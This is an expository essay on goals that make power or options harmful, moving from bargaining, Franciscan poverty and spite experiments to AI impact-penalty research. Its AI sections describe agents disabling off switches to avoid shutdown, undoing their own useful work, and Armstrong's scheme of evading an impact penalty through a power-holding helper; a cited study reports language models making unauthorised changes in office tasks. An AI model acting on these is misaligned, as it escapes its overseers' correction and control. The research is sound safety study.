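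The fundraisers made it easier to give, but they also removed a household's option of giving nothing simply because nobody had asked. After the visit, it could give nothing only by refusing someone or hiding from them. Velleman makes the same point about the dinner invitation, and adds that asking people first whether they want an option usually doesn't help, since asking a man whether he would like to be invited is about as awkward as inviting him. The box on the flyer was a partial exception, since 12% of the households that received one ticked it, apparently finding that easier than refusing someone in person.

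### When leaving the option unused is not enough

Some people give up an easier way of doing something because they value doing it the hard way. In his 1978 book *The Grasshopper*, the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole and could carry it there, but she accepts a rule against this because without it there would be no golf. She can follow the rule while still being able to carry the ball, just as a runner can complete a race properly on a track where nothing stops her from cutting across the middle.

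On Suits's account, then, most games are not power-averse. A golfer who inherits a drone that can drop balls into holes can leave it unused and play as well as before. She resembles Sen's faster more than Velleman's guest, because an obstacle is unnecessary only if there is some way to avoid it.

In his 1971 essay *The Murder of the Impossible*, the mountaineer Reinhold Messner complained that climbers now carried their courage in their rucksacks, in the form of bolts. A climber who can drill bolts into the rock can get up almost any face. On Messner's view, she loses something by carrying bolts even if she never uses them, because no part of the mountain can really stop her. She can still meet his standard by leaving the bolts at home, but it would be harder to get rid of a rescue helicopter that followed her up against her wishes.

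In his book, Suits also imagines a Utopia where machines supply everything that anyone could want. An inhabitant named John Striver misses working and wants to build houses, although anyone there can have a house at once. Suits concludes that Striver's building is a game because the obstacles are unnecessary. The Grasshopper, the book's main character, fears that many people would not think their lives worth living if they came to believe that nothing they did was useful.

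If Striver wants to be useful, refusing to use the machines won't help him, because people still won't need his houses. Destroying the machines would serve his goal if he only wants people to need his houses, though he would need a good deal of power to do it. But if he wants them to need his houses through no doing of his own, nothing he does can restore what he lost to the machines. His goal is then like the wish to live on 2 units because nothing more was available.

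### The Franciscans and the pope

The Franciscans tried to make themselves legally unable to own anything, and for much of the thirteenth century the popes helped them. Under the order's rule of 1223, the friars could not take a house, a place or anything else as their own. They still needed food, clothes, books and somewhere to sleep. In 1230 Pope Gregory IX decided they could use things without owning them, and in 1245 Innocent IV took ownership of the order's goods for the papacy, except where the donors had kept it.

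Nicholas III confirmed the arrangement in 1279 and held that the friars had only the bare use of things, with no right they could defend in court. Bonagratia of Bergamo, who later argued the order's case, compared a friar to a horse, which eats its oats without owning them. The vow therefore required friars to give up their rights to property as well as the property itself. A rich man who never touches his money would not meet this requirement, because he still has a right to the money.

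In December 1322 Pope John XXII ended most of this arrangement. He argued that using something up, as people do with food, cannot be separated from owning it. He asked who could believe that the Roman Church owned an egg or a piece of cheese that someone had given to the friars to eat. He also complained that papal ownership had not made the friars any less concerned with worldly goods. Bonagratia appealed in January 1323, and the pope imprisoned him.

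Almost anyone else would have been glad to own what they were already using, or at least would have had no reason to object. For the friars, ownership was a loss, and they could not undo it by leaving their new rights unused. On John's argument, a friar who ate a piece of bread owned it. The friar could have avoided owning it only by going hungry, or by finding someone else to hold the title and persuading the pope that this made a difference. The friars' goal therefore depended on whether someone else was willing to own what they used.

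John's complaint also shows how narrow such a goal can be. Under the old arrangement, the friars could live in large houses and use well-stocked libraries without breaking their vow, so the order could have great power in Tarsney's sense while owning no property. Critics of the arrangement thought this made the poverty a fiction. Its defenders could answer that the vow was about legal rights, which the friars did lack. An agent that needs to be unable to do one kind of thing may still welcome or seek every other kind of power.

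### When an ordinary goal does better with fewer options

Secrecy removed most of the reason to leave Dana and colleagues' game, and in other cases too it is useful to ask whether an option would still do harm if it were secret. The friars' vow would have been no safer if nobody had known about their rights, and Messner's climber would object to bolts that only she knew she was carrying. In many other cases, an option does harm only because someone else knows about it, and the agent's goal may be as ordinary as getting a good price.

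The economist Thomas Schelling collected cases like this from bargaining. In one, from *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to get it for $16,000. The seller knows that the buyer can pay more and holds out for it. So the buyer makes a public, binding bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

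A buyer's agent whose instructions forbid a higher offer is in the same strong position if the seller knows that nobody can change the instructions in time. Schelling thinks union officials may have a similar reason for persuading their members that the employer can pay $2 an hour. The members would then remove a negotiator who settled for $1.60, and the employer knows it. The United States government can also hold firm in a negotiation if Congress has fixed the government's position by law and won't meet again in time to change it.

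The tactic can fail if the seller finds the person who took the bet and pays a small sum to have the buyer released. If buyer and seller both bind themselves before hearing from each other, there may be no sale. A buyer who can make the bet also has one more option than a buyer who can't, because he can give up his other options. He does well because he can limit himself where the seller will see it. The larger-set argument fails for a buyer who has the money but no way to bind himself.

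The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's essay "Is More Choice Better Than Less?", summarised in Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, attacks the assumption that an extra option can do no harm. Velleman reports Dworkin's example of a night cashier in a convenience store who would rather not be able to open the safe. The cashier knows exactly when he had better open it, which is when someone points a gun at him, but robbers know this too. He may be right to open the safe and still wish he had never been able to.

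Trust can work in the same way. Suppose a sender has $10 and can pass any amount of it to a recipient, who receives three times as much and then decides how much to send back. If the recipient cares only about money and can keep everything, she will return nothing. The sender foresees this and sends nothing, so the recipient gets nothing. Now suppose she can keep at most half. If the sender passes on all $10, it becomes $30, and each of them ends up with $15. Losing the option to keep more than half makes the recipient $15 better off.

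She doesn't value the limit itself. She would do better with a looser one, as long as the sender still came out ahead. If she could keep 60%, the sender would get back $12 for his $10 and she would have $18. She also wouldn't need the limit if she could sign a contract binding her to return the money.

Real senders are more trusting than this. Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021) recounts an experiment that Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995, in which recipients were free to keep everything. Of the 32 senders, 30 sent something, and the average was $5.16. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) notes that senders lost money on average, both in that experiment and in many later ones. The average transfer grew to about $15.50 before it reached the recipient, and since senders got back less than they had sent, recipients kept more than $10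 of it, rather than ending up with nothing as the theory predicts. Being free to keep everything cost them less than $5 compared with a recipient who could keep only half and whose sender passed on the full $10.

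## Goals of having little effect or keeping things as they are

An agent may want to leave the world much as it would have been without it. AI researchers call this *low impact*, and some have tried to build it into agents because nobody can list in advance everything an agent should leave alone. *Low impact*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes an AI that has to paint all cars pink. If it also wanted to have little impact, we could hope it wouldn't use self-replicating machines that kept replicating after the last car was pink.

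Wanting to have little effect is different from wanting the world to stay as it is now, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose poachers are going to take ten fish from a lake this year. A camper who wants to leave no trace has no use for guards, because the poaching isn't her doing. A warden who wants the lake to keep its fish does need them. If each guard saves one fish, the lake loses eight fish with two guards and none with ten.

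Preservation goals like the warden's can therefore make power useful, even when the agent wants to preserve somebody else's power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes an AI that would try to sustain and increase people's ability to reach a wide variety of goals. According to the paper, such an AI would probably protect its own existence and functioning.

Whether power would harm the camper depends on what she means by "no trace". Suppose an admirer leaves a truck at her campsite overnight. If she compares the lake with how it would have been had she never come, the truck and the flattened grass count as her effects. She can drive the truck away, but that burns fuel and leaves tracks, so the best result she can get is worse than it was before the truck arrived, and her goal is power-averse. If she instead compares the lake with how it would have been had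 she come and stayed in her tent all week, she has had no effect, because the truck would have arrived anyway. Her goal then gives her a reason not to fetch a truck herself, but being given one does her no harm.

### Measuring impact by what the agent could do

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures an action's impact by how much it changes what the agent could achieve. The paper's method, *attainable utility preservation*, is for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to collect a numerical reward. The designer sets a reward for the task and picks some *auxiliary goals*, which the agent isn't supposed to pursue. Before acting, the agent estimates how well it could do at each auxiliary goal if it took the action and then pursued only that goal. It compares this with how well it could do if it did nothing for one step instead.

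Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, average these differences. An action a in situation s then earns

R(s, a) − λ × the average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no action)|

where R is the task reward, Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose an agent could score 3 and 5 on two auxiliary goals if it did nothing. Taking over a factory would complete a task worth 2, but would also let the agent score 9 and 11 on those goals. Both scores rise by 6, so the average change is 6. If λ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × 6 = 3, for a total of 2 − 3 = −1. Doing nothing earns 0, so the agent leaves the task undone. If λ were 0.3, the penalty would be 1.8 and the agent would take over the factory.

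The formula penalises losses of ability as well as gains. An action that cut the scores from 3 and 5 to 0 and 2 would receive a penalty of 1.5. If one score rose by 4 and the other fell by 4, the average change would be 4, because the two don't cancel.

Losses are penalised because the designer may have specified the task wrongly and want to correct it later. If a factory robot has smashed the equipment by then, the correction comes too late. Turner and colleagues hoped that an agent which stayed able to pursue many randomly chosen goals would also stay able to pursue the right one, even though nobody had told it what that was.

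The clearest case for penalising gains is when the designers are about to switch the agent off. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve anything, so hiding to keep its abilities counts as a gain compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding.

Looking only one step ahead can miss most of this gain. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns 1 point per step, and each step counts 0.4% less than the one before. An agent that disables its off switch now can expect a total of 250 points. One that does nothing for a step and then disables the switch can expect 249. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore based on a difference of 1 point, although an agent that never disabled the switch would lose nearly all of the 250. To fix this, Turner and colleagues assume that the agent does nothing for several more steps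 in both cases, and compare its abilities after that.

This agent is more like the camper who compares her week with staying in her tent. If 10 units of a resource turn up overnight, its abilities rise whether or not it acts, so it incurs no penalty. Getting rid of the units would lower its abilities and incur a penalty. The agent would refuse to go and get the units but would keep them if they turned up on their own.

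The 2019 version could even penalize an agent less for later gains if it had already received a windfall. It adds up the changes and divides the sum by the total the agent could score after doing nothing. In the factory example, the changes add up to 12 and the total is 8, which gives 1.5 before weighting. If the agent had started with scores of 30 and 50, the total would be 80 and the same changes would give 0.15.

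In 2020 Turner proposed a variant that penalises only gains and uses the agent's own task as its single auxiliary goal. He reasoned that agents seek power to do better at their own goals, so the penalty should discourage an agent from becoming better able to achieve its own goal. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he explained that an agent tasked with making widgets would be penalised for greatly increasing its ability to make them, but not for making them.

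Victoria Krakovna, who works on side effects at DeepMind, objected with the example of an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory. It would be penalized for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its task, but not for letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, unless the pandemic made it better at designing viruses. Rohin Shah doubted that the line between doing a task and getting better at it was clear enough. For example, it is unclear whether a factory manager who must not increase production capacity may repair a broken machine or switch to a steel that causes fewer defects.

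### Choosing a baseline

Any measure of impact needs something to compare the world with, which researchers call a *baseline*. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treated the choice of baseline as separate from the choice of how to measure the difference from it. Their own measure, *relative reachability*, looks at how easily the agent could bring about each possible state of its world. Reachability is 1 for the state it is already in, a little less for one a few steps away and 0 for one it can never reach. The penalty is

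the average over all states of max(reachability from the baseline − reachability now, 0)

Suppose there are three states, with reachabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 from the baseline and 0.9, 0 and 0.7 now. The agent has lost 0.9 on the second state and gained 0.2 on the third, but only losses count, so the penalty is 0.9 ÷ 3 = 0.3. An agent that breaks a hundred vases loses access to more states than one that breaks a single vase, so its penalty is larger. A simpler test, based only on whether the agent could still get back to the baseline, would give the same result in both cases. Relative reachability doesn't discourage gaining power, because there is no penalty for being able to reach more states than before.

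The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. This is in effect the warden's goal, and it penalises changes the agent did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can never again reach a state that contains it. The agent therefore takes the dish off the belt. The researchers call this behaviour *interference*.

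In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) defined an agent as having an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed, some behaviour would still score better than the default, such as doing nothing. An agent that earns a bonus for every task it could still do later has this incentive. It has a reason to stop someone from eating food, for example, because it can't use eaten food in a later task. They changed the bonus so that the agent gains nothing by being better placed for a future task than it would have been under the default, and proved that, in worlds where nothing happens by chance, this removes the incentive to interfere.

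Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to take it. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own useful work, which is called *offsetting*. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent receives a penalty for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent does best by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, gave the example of an AI that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

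Turner and colleagues instead used a *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given what the agent has already done. The penalty for rescuing the vase applies only once, when the agent also collects the reward, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back afterward.

An agent penalized for each action's effects, compared with doing nothing at that point, has no reason to undo harm it has set in motion. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it shuts the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Turner added on AXRP that shutting the door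 could increase the penalty, because saving the vase would be another change.

Krakovna and colleagues recommend going back to the baseline in which the agent has done nothing from the start. This baseline gives the agent a reason to shut the door, but it also brings back Filan's worry that the agent would undo the cancer cure. We want an agent to undo the draught and not the cure, though both are effects of what it did. Filan discussed two ways to tell them apart. The agent might undo the effects of its means but not those of its ends, or it might correct what the wind does but not what people do. Turner expected both approaches to get messy and to leave loopholes.

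Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. An agent driving along a winding road will crash if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a stepwise penalty would not apply if the agent spilled coffee all over the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### Experiments with impact penalties

Most of the early experiments took place in *gridworlds*, simulated worlds of a few dozen squares. Turner and colleagues' 2019 tests gave the agent five chances to do something its designers would not want: push a crate into a corner for good, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or stop a pallet that was on its way to someone. An agent with no penalty pushed the crate into the corner and bumped into the person, while every agent with a penalty avoided both. The designs' results differed on the other three tests. All the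 versions in the table except the one with no penalty looked several steps ahead.

| Penalty | Leaves its off switch alone | Leaves the vase safe | Lets the pallet pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, did-nothing baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
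| Attainable utility, losses only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, did-nothing baseline | No | No | Yes |

The off-switch test is the closest to power-seeking. Both penalties that counted only losses failed it, because staying switched on never reduces what an agent can do. Krakovna and colleagues found the same with the did-nothing baseline. But in their version of the test, agents with a starting-state baseline left the switch alone, so the result for that baseline seems to depend on how the test is set up.

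Krakovna and colleagues also found that a badly chosen penalty can be worse than none. They scored agents from 0 (the unwanted behaviour) to 1 (the best possible behaviour). In the sushi restaurant test, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8, since it had no particular reason to touch the dish. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state. In the vase test, an agent without a penalty scored 0.98, while one with the standard relative reachability penalty and a did-nothing baseline scored 0.

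In their 2020 experiments, Turner and colleagues moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells that didn't count toward its reward. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from images the agent had collected while moving at random.

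On the easiest task, the agent caused 27.8% as many side effects as one trained the same way without the penalty. On a version with more green cells, it caused 63% as many and earned less reward. On a task where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39% as many and earned 11% more reward. On a fourth task, which involved removing cells, the penalty prevented only a quarter of the side effects. A cruder penalty for any change from the starting state prevented more of them, but an agent trained with it usually earned no reward when cells appeared at random.

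The agent's behavior depended heavily on the weight of the penalty. When Turner and colleagues raised the weight far enough in SafeLife, the agent stopped moving. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the game and left the agent unable to do anything more, so the agent never reached the goal at any weight above 1.

SafeLife shows that the method can protect things its designers didn't mention, in a world too large for anyone to list them all. It is weak evidence about power, because the agent had no people to overpower and no machines to build. By 2021 Turner had become less hopeful about using impact penalties to control very capable AI. He told AXRP that even if the penalty worked, competition would push companies to keep lowering it so that their systems could do more. Training might also produce an agent with a different goal from the one its designers wrote down, which a better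 formula would not prevent.

Researchers still use parts of these methods. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only harmful effects. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply a similar penalty to language-model agents. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjust the penalty's weight as mistakes occur.

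Side effects are still a practical problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the runs, the model made a change that the user had not authorised, such as forwarding one of two emails that fitted the request instead of asking which one the user meant. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the figure was 12.8%, or 4.1% without the ambiguous tasks, where the model should have asked before changing anything.

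This test compares the model's actions with what the user permitted, rather than with what would have happened if the model had done nothing. A model that always passed would be following a rule about its own actions, and could still have an enormous effect on the world if someone authorised it.

### A helper that holds the power

In 2020 the researcher Stuart Armstrong raised an objection that applies even if an attainable-utility penalty is heavy and its baseline is well chosen. The penalty depends on what the agent itself could do, so the agent can build a helper and let the helper have the power. This resembles the trust that acquires things for an agent with a rule against acquiring. But here, counting the helper's powers as the agent's own isn't enough alone to fix the problem, because the agent can design the helper so that the agent itself can never use those powers.

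Armstrong illustrated this with an agent that wants to press a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Devices along the corridor would let it teleport anywhere. Its one auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that it could reach only by teleporting, so its score on that goal depends on how far it is from the nearest device. On its own, the agent zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from a device so that its score doesn't change.

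If the agent can build a helper from materials nearby, it does so without getting any closer to a teleportation device, then does nothing for the rest of time, which incurs no penalty. Meanwhile, the helper walks to the nearest device, teleports to the end of the corridor and presses the blue button. This plan is worthwhile whenever walking there would take at least three turns longer than building the helper.

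The same trick works in the factory example, where the penalty was 3 because the agent could have used the factory to raise its auxiliary scores from 3 and 5 to 9 and 11. Suppose a helper runs the factory instead, and will dismantle itself if the agent starts to pursue either auxiliary goal. The agent's scores on those goals are still 3 and 5, so the penalty is 0 and the task is worth its full 2. Since the agent never pursues those goals, the helper keeps the factory.

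Armstrong thought the part of his argument most open to criticism was how the agent would build the helper. A half-finished machine that could serve any purpose would raise the agent's scores, and the agent would be penalized. He suggested the agent could avoid this by deciding exactly how the helper would behave, then building it to that plan. He had shown this could work in particular gridworlds, and he expected a superintelligent agent to manage it in most situations, since nobody had proved it impossible.

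Turner's variant, which uses the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal, was partly a reply to this kind of loophole. A helper could keep the penalty at zero only by stopping the agent from getting better at its own task, which would seem to leave the agent no reason to build it. Armstrong answered that the helper's behavior could depend on when it is finished. If the agent finishes it on schedule, the helper restrains the agent for one turn and then pursues the task with full power. If the agent pauses and finishes a turn late, the helper starts on the task at once. Building and pausing then lead to the same expected result at every step, so building incurs no penalty. Turner broadly accepted Armstrong's diagnosis that such penalties fail when an agent can restrict its own future actions, but didn't think this showed that every impact measure must fail.

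The helper undermines relative reachability less. Armstrong found that a helper can let an agent become stronger than a penalty on gains is meant to allow, but not weaker than a penalty on losses allows. Relative reachability penalises only losses, so an agent doesn't need a helper to gain power without being penalised. The penalty is therefore better at protecting vases than at keeping an agent weak.

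A more recent approach relies less on the impact penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. For agents that create other agents, one theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that any of the safety goals will fail, provided that the agent has learned all five goals accurately enough and plans nearly as well as possible.

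Whether the low-impact goal would count one of Armstrong's helpers as an impact depends on which auxiliary goals are chosen. Nayebi's examples are a working off switch and an intact power supply, so a helper that left both alone would not count. Protection would then have to come from the goals ranked above low impact, especially deference to humans.

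## Goals about rank, envy and spite

An agent that wants to have little effect compares the world with how it would have been without the agent. Other agents compare what they have with what other people have. The simplest goal of this kind is

u = x − β·m

where x is what the agent holds, m is the average that the others hold, and β is how much the comparison matters to the agent. The goal is *positional* if β is greater than 0. An agent with a *pure rank goal* ignores the size of the gaps and cares only about how many people are above and below it. Cooper and García-Peñalosa (1998), in *Status Effects and Negative Utility Growth*, give a consumer a point for each of her peers who has less of a status good than she has, and take one away for each who has more.

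*Spite* means valuing other people's losses for their own sake. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024) distinguishes it from punishment, which uses harm as a means to something else. In one experiment the article cites, chimpanzees were most likely to cut off a partner's food in response to theft. In another, capuchin monkeys cut off a partner who had more than they did, regardless of how the partner had got it. The article treats the capuchins' behaviour as spite, but a positional goal would explain it too, since an agent with such a goal does better whenever the others lose something. A monkey that was spiteful towards everyone would also have cut off a partner who had less.

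### When someone else gains more

If the others' holdings stay the same, each extra unit the agent gets raises a positional u by 1 and can't lower the agent's rank. A purely spiteful agent, for which u = −m, gets nothing from wealth itself, but it can leave the wealth idle or spend it on harming others. None of these goals is power-averse when only the agent gains.

A gain can leave the agent worse off when it comes with a larger gain for somebody else. Suppose an agent with β = 0.8 has one rival, and a deal would give the agent 2 and the rival 4. The agent's utility would change by 2 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2, so it turns the deal down. It would break even if the rival got 2.5. In general, the agent loses when the others' average gain is more than 1/β times its own. An agent with a pure rank goal would object to the deal only if the rival drew level with it or overtook it.

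The gains may arrive whether or not the agent agrees, for instance because a new railway makes both farms more valuable. If the agent then throws away its gain of 2, the rival still has its gain of 4, and the agent's loss grows from 1.2 to 3.2. Free disposal fails here because the agent can dispose of its own gain but not the rival's.

Suppose the agent can also destroy the rival's property by spending a quarter of a unit for each unit destroyed. It spends 1 of its 2 units to destroy all 4 of the rival's, and its position relative to the rival is then 1 unit better than before the railway came. So a positional agent can use power to destroy what a rival owns, a use that an agent with an ordinary goal lacks. A spiteful agent has little other use for power.

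### Disliking being ahead

Some people would rather not be too far ahead of others. The economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, model people who dislike inequality in both directions. For two people, with x for one's own money and y for the other's, the utility is

x − α·(y − x) when behind, and x − γ·(x − y) when ahead

where α is how much one minds being behind and γ how much one minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that γ is no larger than α, because surveys suggest that people mind being behind more.

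Such a person gains from equal growth however large α and γ are, because x rises while the gap stays the same. Suppose she and the other person both start with 10, and a deal gives her 2 more and the other person 4 more. Her utility is then 12 − 2α, which is lower than her original 10 only if α is more than 1.

When she is ahead, each dollar that only she gains adds 1 − γ to her utility. If γ were 1.2 and she had 10 to the other's 6, her utility would be 10 − 1.2 × 4 = 5.2. Two more dollars would lower it to 4.8. Fehr and Schmidt exclude this case by requiring γ to be less than 1. They find it very implausible that a person would be prepared to throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead, as she would be with γ at 1 or more. They set no upper limit on α. Someone behind with α = 4 would give up a dollar to cost the other person $1.25, and they think bargaining experiments show that some people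 mind being behind that much.

Even with a γ of 1.2, gaining money would harm her, and so make her power-averse, only if she could neither give it away nor throw it away. With 10 dollars to the other's 6, she does best to give 2, which leaves them with 8 each and gives her a utility of 8. With 12 to the other's 6, she can give 3 and reach a utility of 9. The extra money helps her because giving closes the gap twice as fast as throwing money away.

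Fehr and Schmidt also exclude people who enjoy being ahead. They believe that such people exist but make almost no difference to the experimental outcomes they were trying to explain.

### Equal growth

If everyone gains the same amount g, a positional agent's utility rises by (1 − β)·g. When β is 0.8, a gain of 10 for everyone raises its utility by only 2. When β is 1, its utility doesn't change. An equal gain also does nothing for a pure rank goal, because nobody moves up or down. *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), The Harvard Crimson's review of the economist Fred Hirsch's book *Social Limits to Growth*, compares this to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe to see better and soon everyone else does too.

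Hirsch thought growth would disappoint people even if they didn't care about rank. He coined the term *positional goods*, which economists and philosophers have since used in several ways. Tyssedal (2025) argues in *What is a positional good?* that Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly so, such as old masters, access to the seashore and jobs at the top. Suppose ten families want a house by the sea for the view, but there are only three houses. The three richest families will get them. If every family's income doubles, the same three will get them at a higher price.

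The other seven families have ordinary goals. Each would welcome a rise that nobody else received, and other families' rises hurt it only by pushing up prices. The harm comes from their situation rather than their goals, as it does when a thief comes for an agent's 12 units.

People may also spend more and more competing for such goods. Hirsch's example was education, where candidates study longer to qualify for jobs that once required less. Tyssedal adds that the competition is strictly *zero-sum*, meaning one person's gain is always another's loss, only if supply is completely fixed. For example, adding a few houses to a suburb doesn't necessarily spoil it.

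The economist Robert Frank calls something a "positional good" if people value it largely by comparison with what others have. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), he likens spending on such goods to an arms race, in which two countries both buy more weapons and neither ends up safer. When top earners build larger houses, the people just below them come to expect larger ones, and so on down the income scale. The median new house in the United States grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase that standard theories predicted. Frank doesn't think envy is the main cause, because a family that spends less on housing than its neighbours may have to send its children to a worse school.

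In Cooper and García-Peñalosa's model, growth makes people worse off in the long run. A consumer gains a point for being ahead of a peer, and that peer loses one, so the points in a group always add up to zero. Firms can still profit by making the status good more prestigious, which makes each point matter more. Consumers then spend more on it and less on goods they enjoy for their own sake, and researchers move from improving ordinary goods to improving status goods. No consumer is hurt by her own income, but one who stopped buying the status good would come last, so they all keep buying it.

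### Choosing between two worlds

According to Harvard Magazine, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health whether they would accept a gain that left them with less than other people. Respondents chose between a world where they had twice as much as others and one where they had twice as much as in the first world but less than everyone else. When the question was about income, 48% chose the first world.

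In the best-known version of the question, people choose between earning $50,000 where others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 where others earn $200,000. A positional agent who subtracts β times others' income from her own values the first world at 50 − 25β and the second at 100 − 200β, in thousands of dollars, so she should choose the first if β is above about 0.29. Moving to the second world would then double her income but leave her worse off.

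Frank describes a similar pair of questions. Most people say they would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would rather have four weeks of vacation where others have six than two weeks where others have one. He concludes that people care more about their relative position in housing than in vacation time. But the two questions offer different trades, and under the formula for a positional goal, someone with β = 0.3 for both houses and vacations would give both popular answers.

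Later surveys give his conclusion better support. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes several of them. In a random sample of Swedes, Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues found that income and cars were highly positional compared with leisure and car safety. Francisco Alpizar and colleagues found that houses and cars were more positional than vacations and insurance, though people also cared considerably about their relative position in those. They estimated that about 45% of the value of extra income came from having more relative to others, which corresponds to a β of 0.45. A person with that β would accept the deal that gives her 2 and her rival 4, because 2 − 0.45 × 4 = 0.2, which is slightly above zero.

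All these choices are hypothetical. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how the survey is designed and how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices show that they care about real income. Such surveys usually tell people to assume that prices are the same in both worlds. A respondent who suspects anyway that a house would cost more among richer neighbours could choose the first world without caring about rank.

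### Paying to make others poorer

*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) describes a real-money experiment with 116 people, mostly students. They sat behind screens in groups of four and placed bets over ten rounds. Two players in each group, picked by alphabetical order of surname, received more to bet with and then a large gift. These two then had about £11 each on average, and the other two had about £6. Each player could then pay to destroy, or "burn", other players' money at a price of 2% to 25% of the amount burned, but nobody could gain money by doing so.

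Of the players, 62.5% burned something, and players lost an average of 48.7% of their earnings. The richest generally lost most. This fits a positional goal, but other results fit it less well. Burning one unit of another player's money lowers the average of the three other players by a third of a unit, which is worth β/3 to a positional player. Such a player should therefore burn at the lowest price if β is above 0.06, but at the highest only if β is above 0.75. Fewer players should then have burned at the high price, but Zizzo and Oswald found no such relationship, although people did burn smaller amounts when the price reached 25%.

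The poorer players also cared where the money had come from. They burned undeserved gifts much more heavily than winnings from bets, though someone who cared only about the totals would have had no reason to. Some of the richer players expected the others to burn their money and wanted to burn first. One later wrote of having "fried them first". In a separate experiment, Zizzo carried out only one randomly chosen player's decisions, which removed most of the reason to burn first, and the results were broadly similar. So resentment of unfairness probably explains a good deal of the burning, and fear of retaliation rather less.

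Other experiments separate spite from a sense of fairness more clearly. *Spite and Development* (Fehr, Hoff and Kshetramade, 2008) describes one in which people could contribute to a common project and then pay to punish each other. When punishment cost the victim more than the punisher, about 13% contributed nothing and punished those who had contributed. This kind of punishment disappeared when each dollar spent took only a dollar from the victim. The punishers apparently wanted to increase their lead over the contributors.

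Fehr and colleagues also cite Paul van Lange's study of more than 2,000 people in the Netherlands. Between 12% and 13% made choices such as taking 480 for themselves and 80 for another person instead of 540 and 280. They gave up 60 to prevent the other person from getting 200 more, which would require a β of at least 0.3.

Fehr and colleagues ran an experiment with 621 men in villages in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India. One man could send his 50 rupees, about a day's unskilled wage, to a second man. The experimenters tripled the money, and the second man could either share everything he then had equally or keep it all. A third man, who had 100 rupees, could pay 2 rupees to take 10 from the second. If the second man shared, all three had 100 rupees. Between 61% and 73% of the third men, depending on the players' castes, still chose to punish the second man if he shared. Asked why, many said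 things like "I want to defeat B", meaning the second man. Having nothing to do in the game but punish may have encouraged the third men to do it, but that wouldn't explain these remarks.

In a related set of choices, men decided between two ways of paying themselves and a partner from the same village. In two of the choices, a man could get 10 rupees more if he let his partner gain much more.

| Payments if he refuses | Payments if he accepts | High-caste men who refused | Low-caste men who refused |
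|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for him, 100 for partner | 110 for him, 180 for partner | 44% | 29% |
| 150 for him, 100 for partner | 160 for him, 160 for partner | 30% | 33% |

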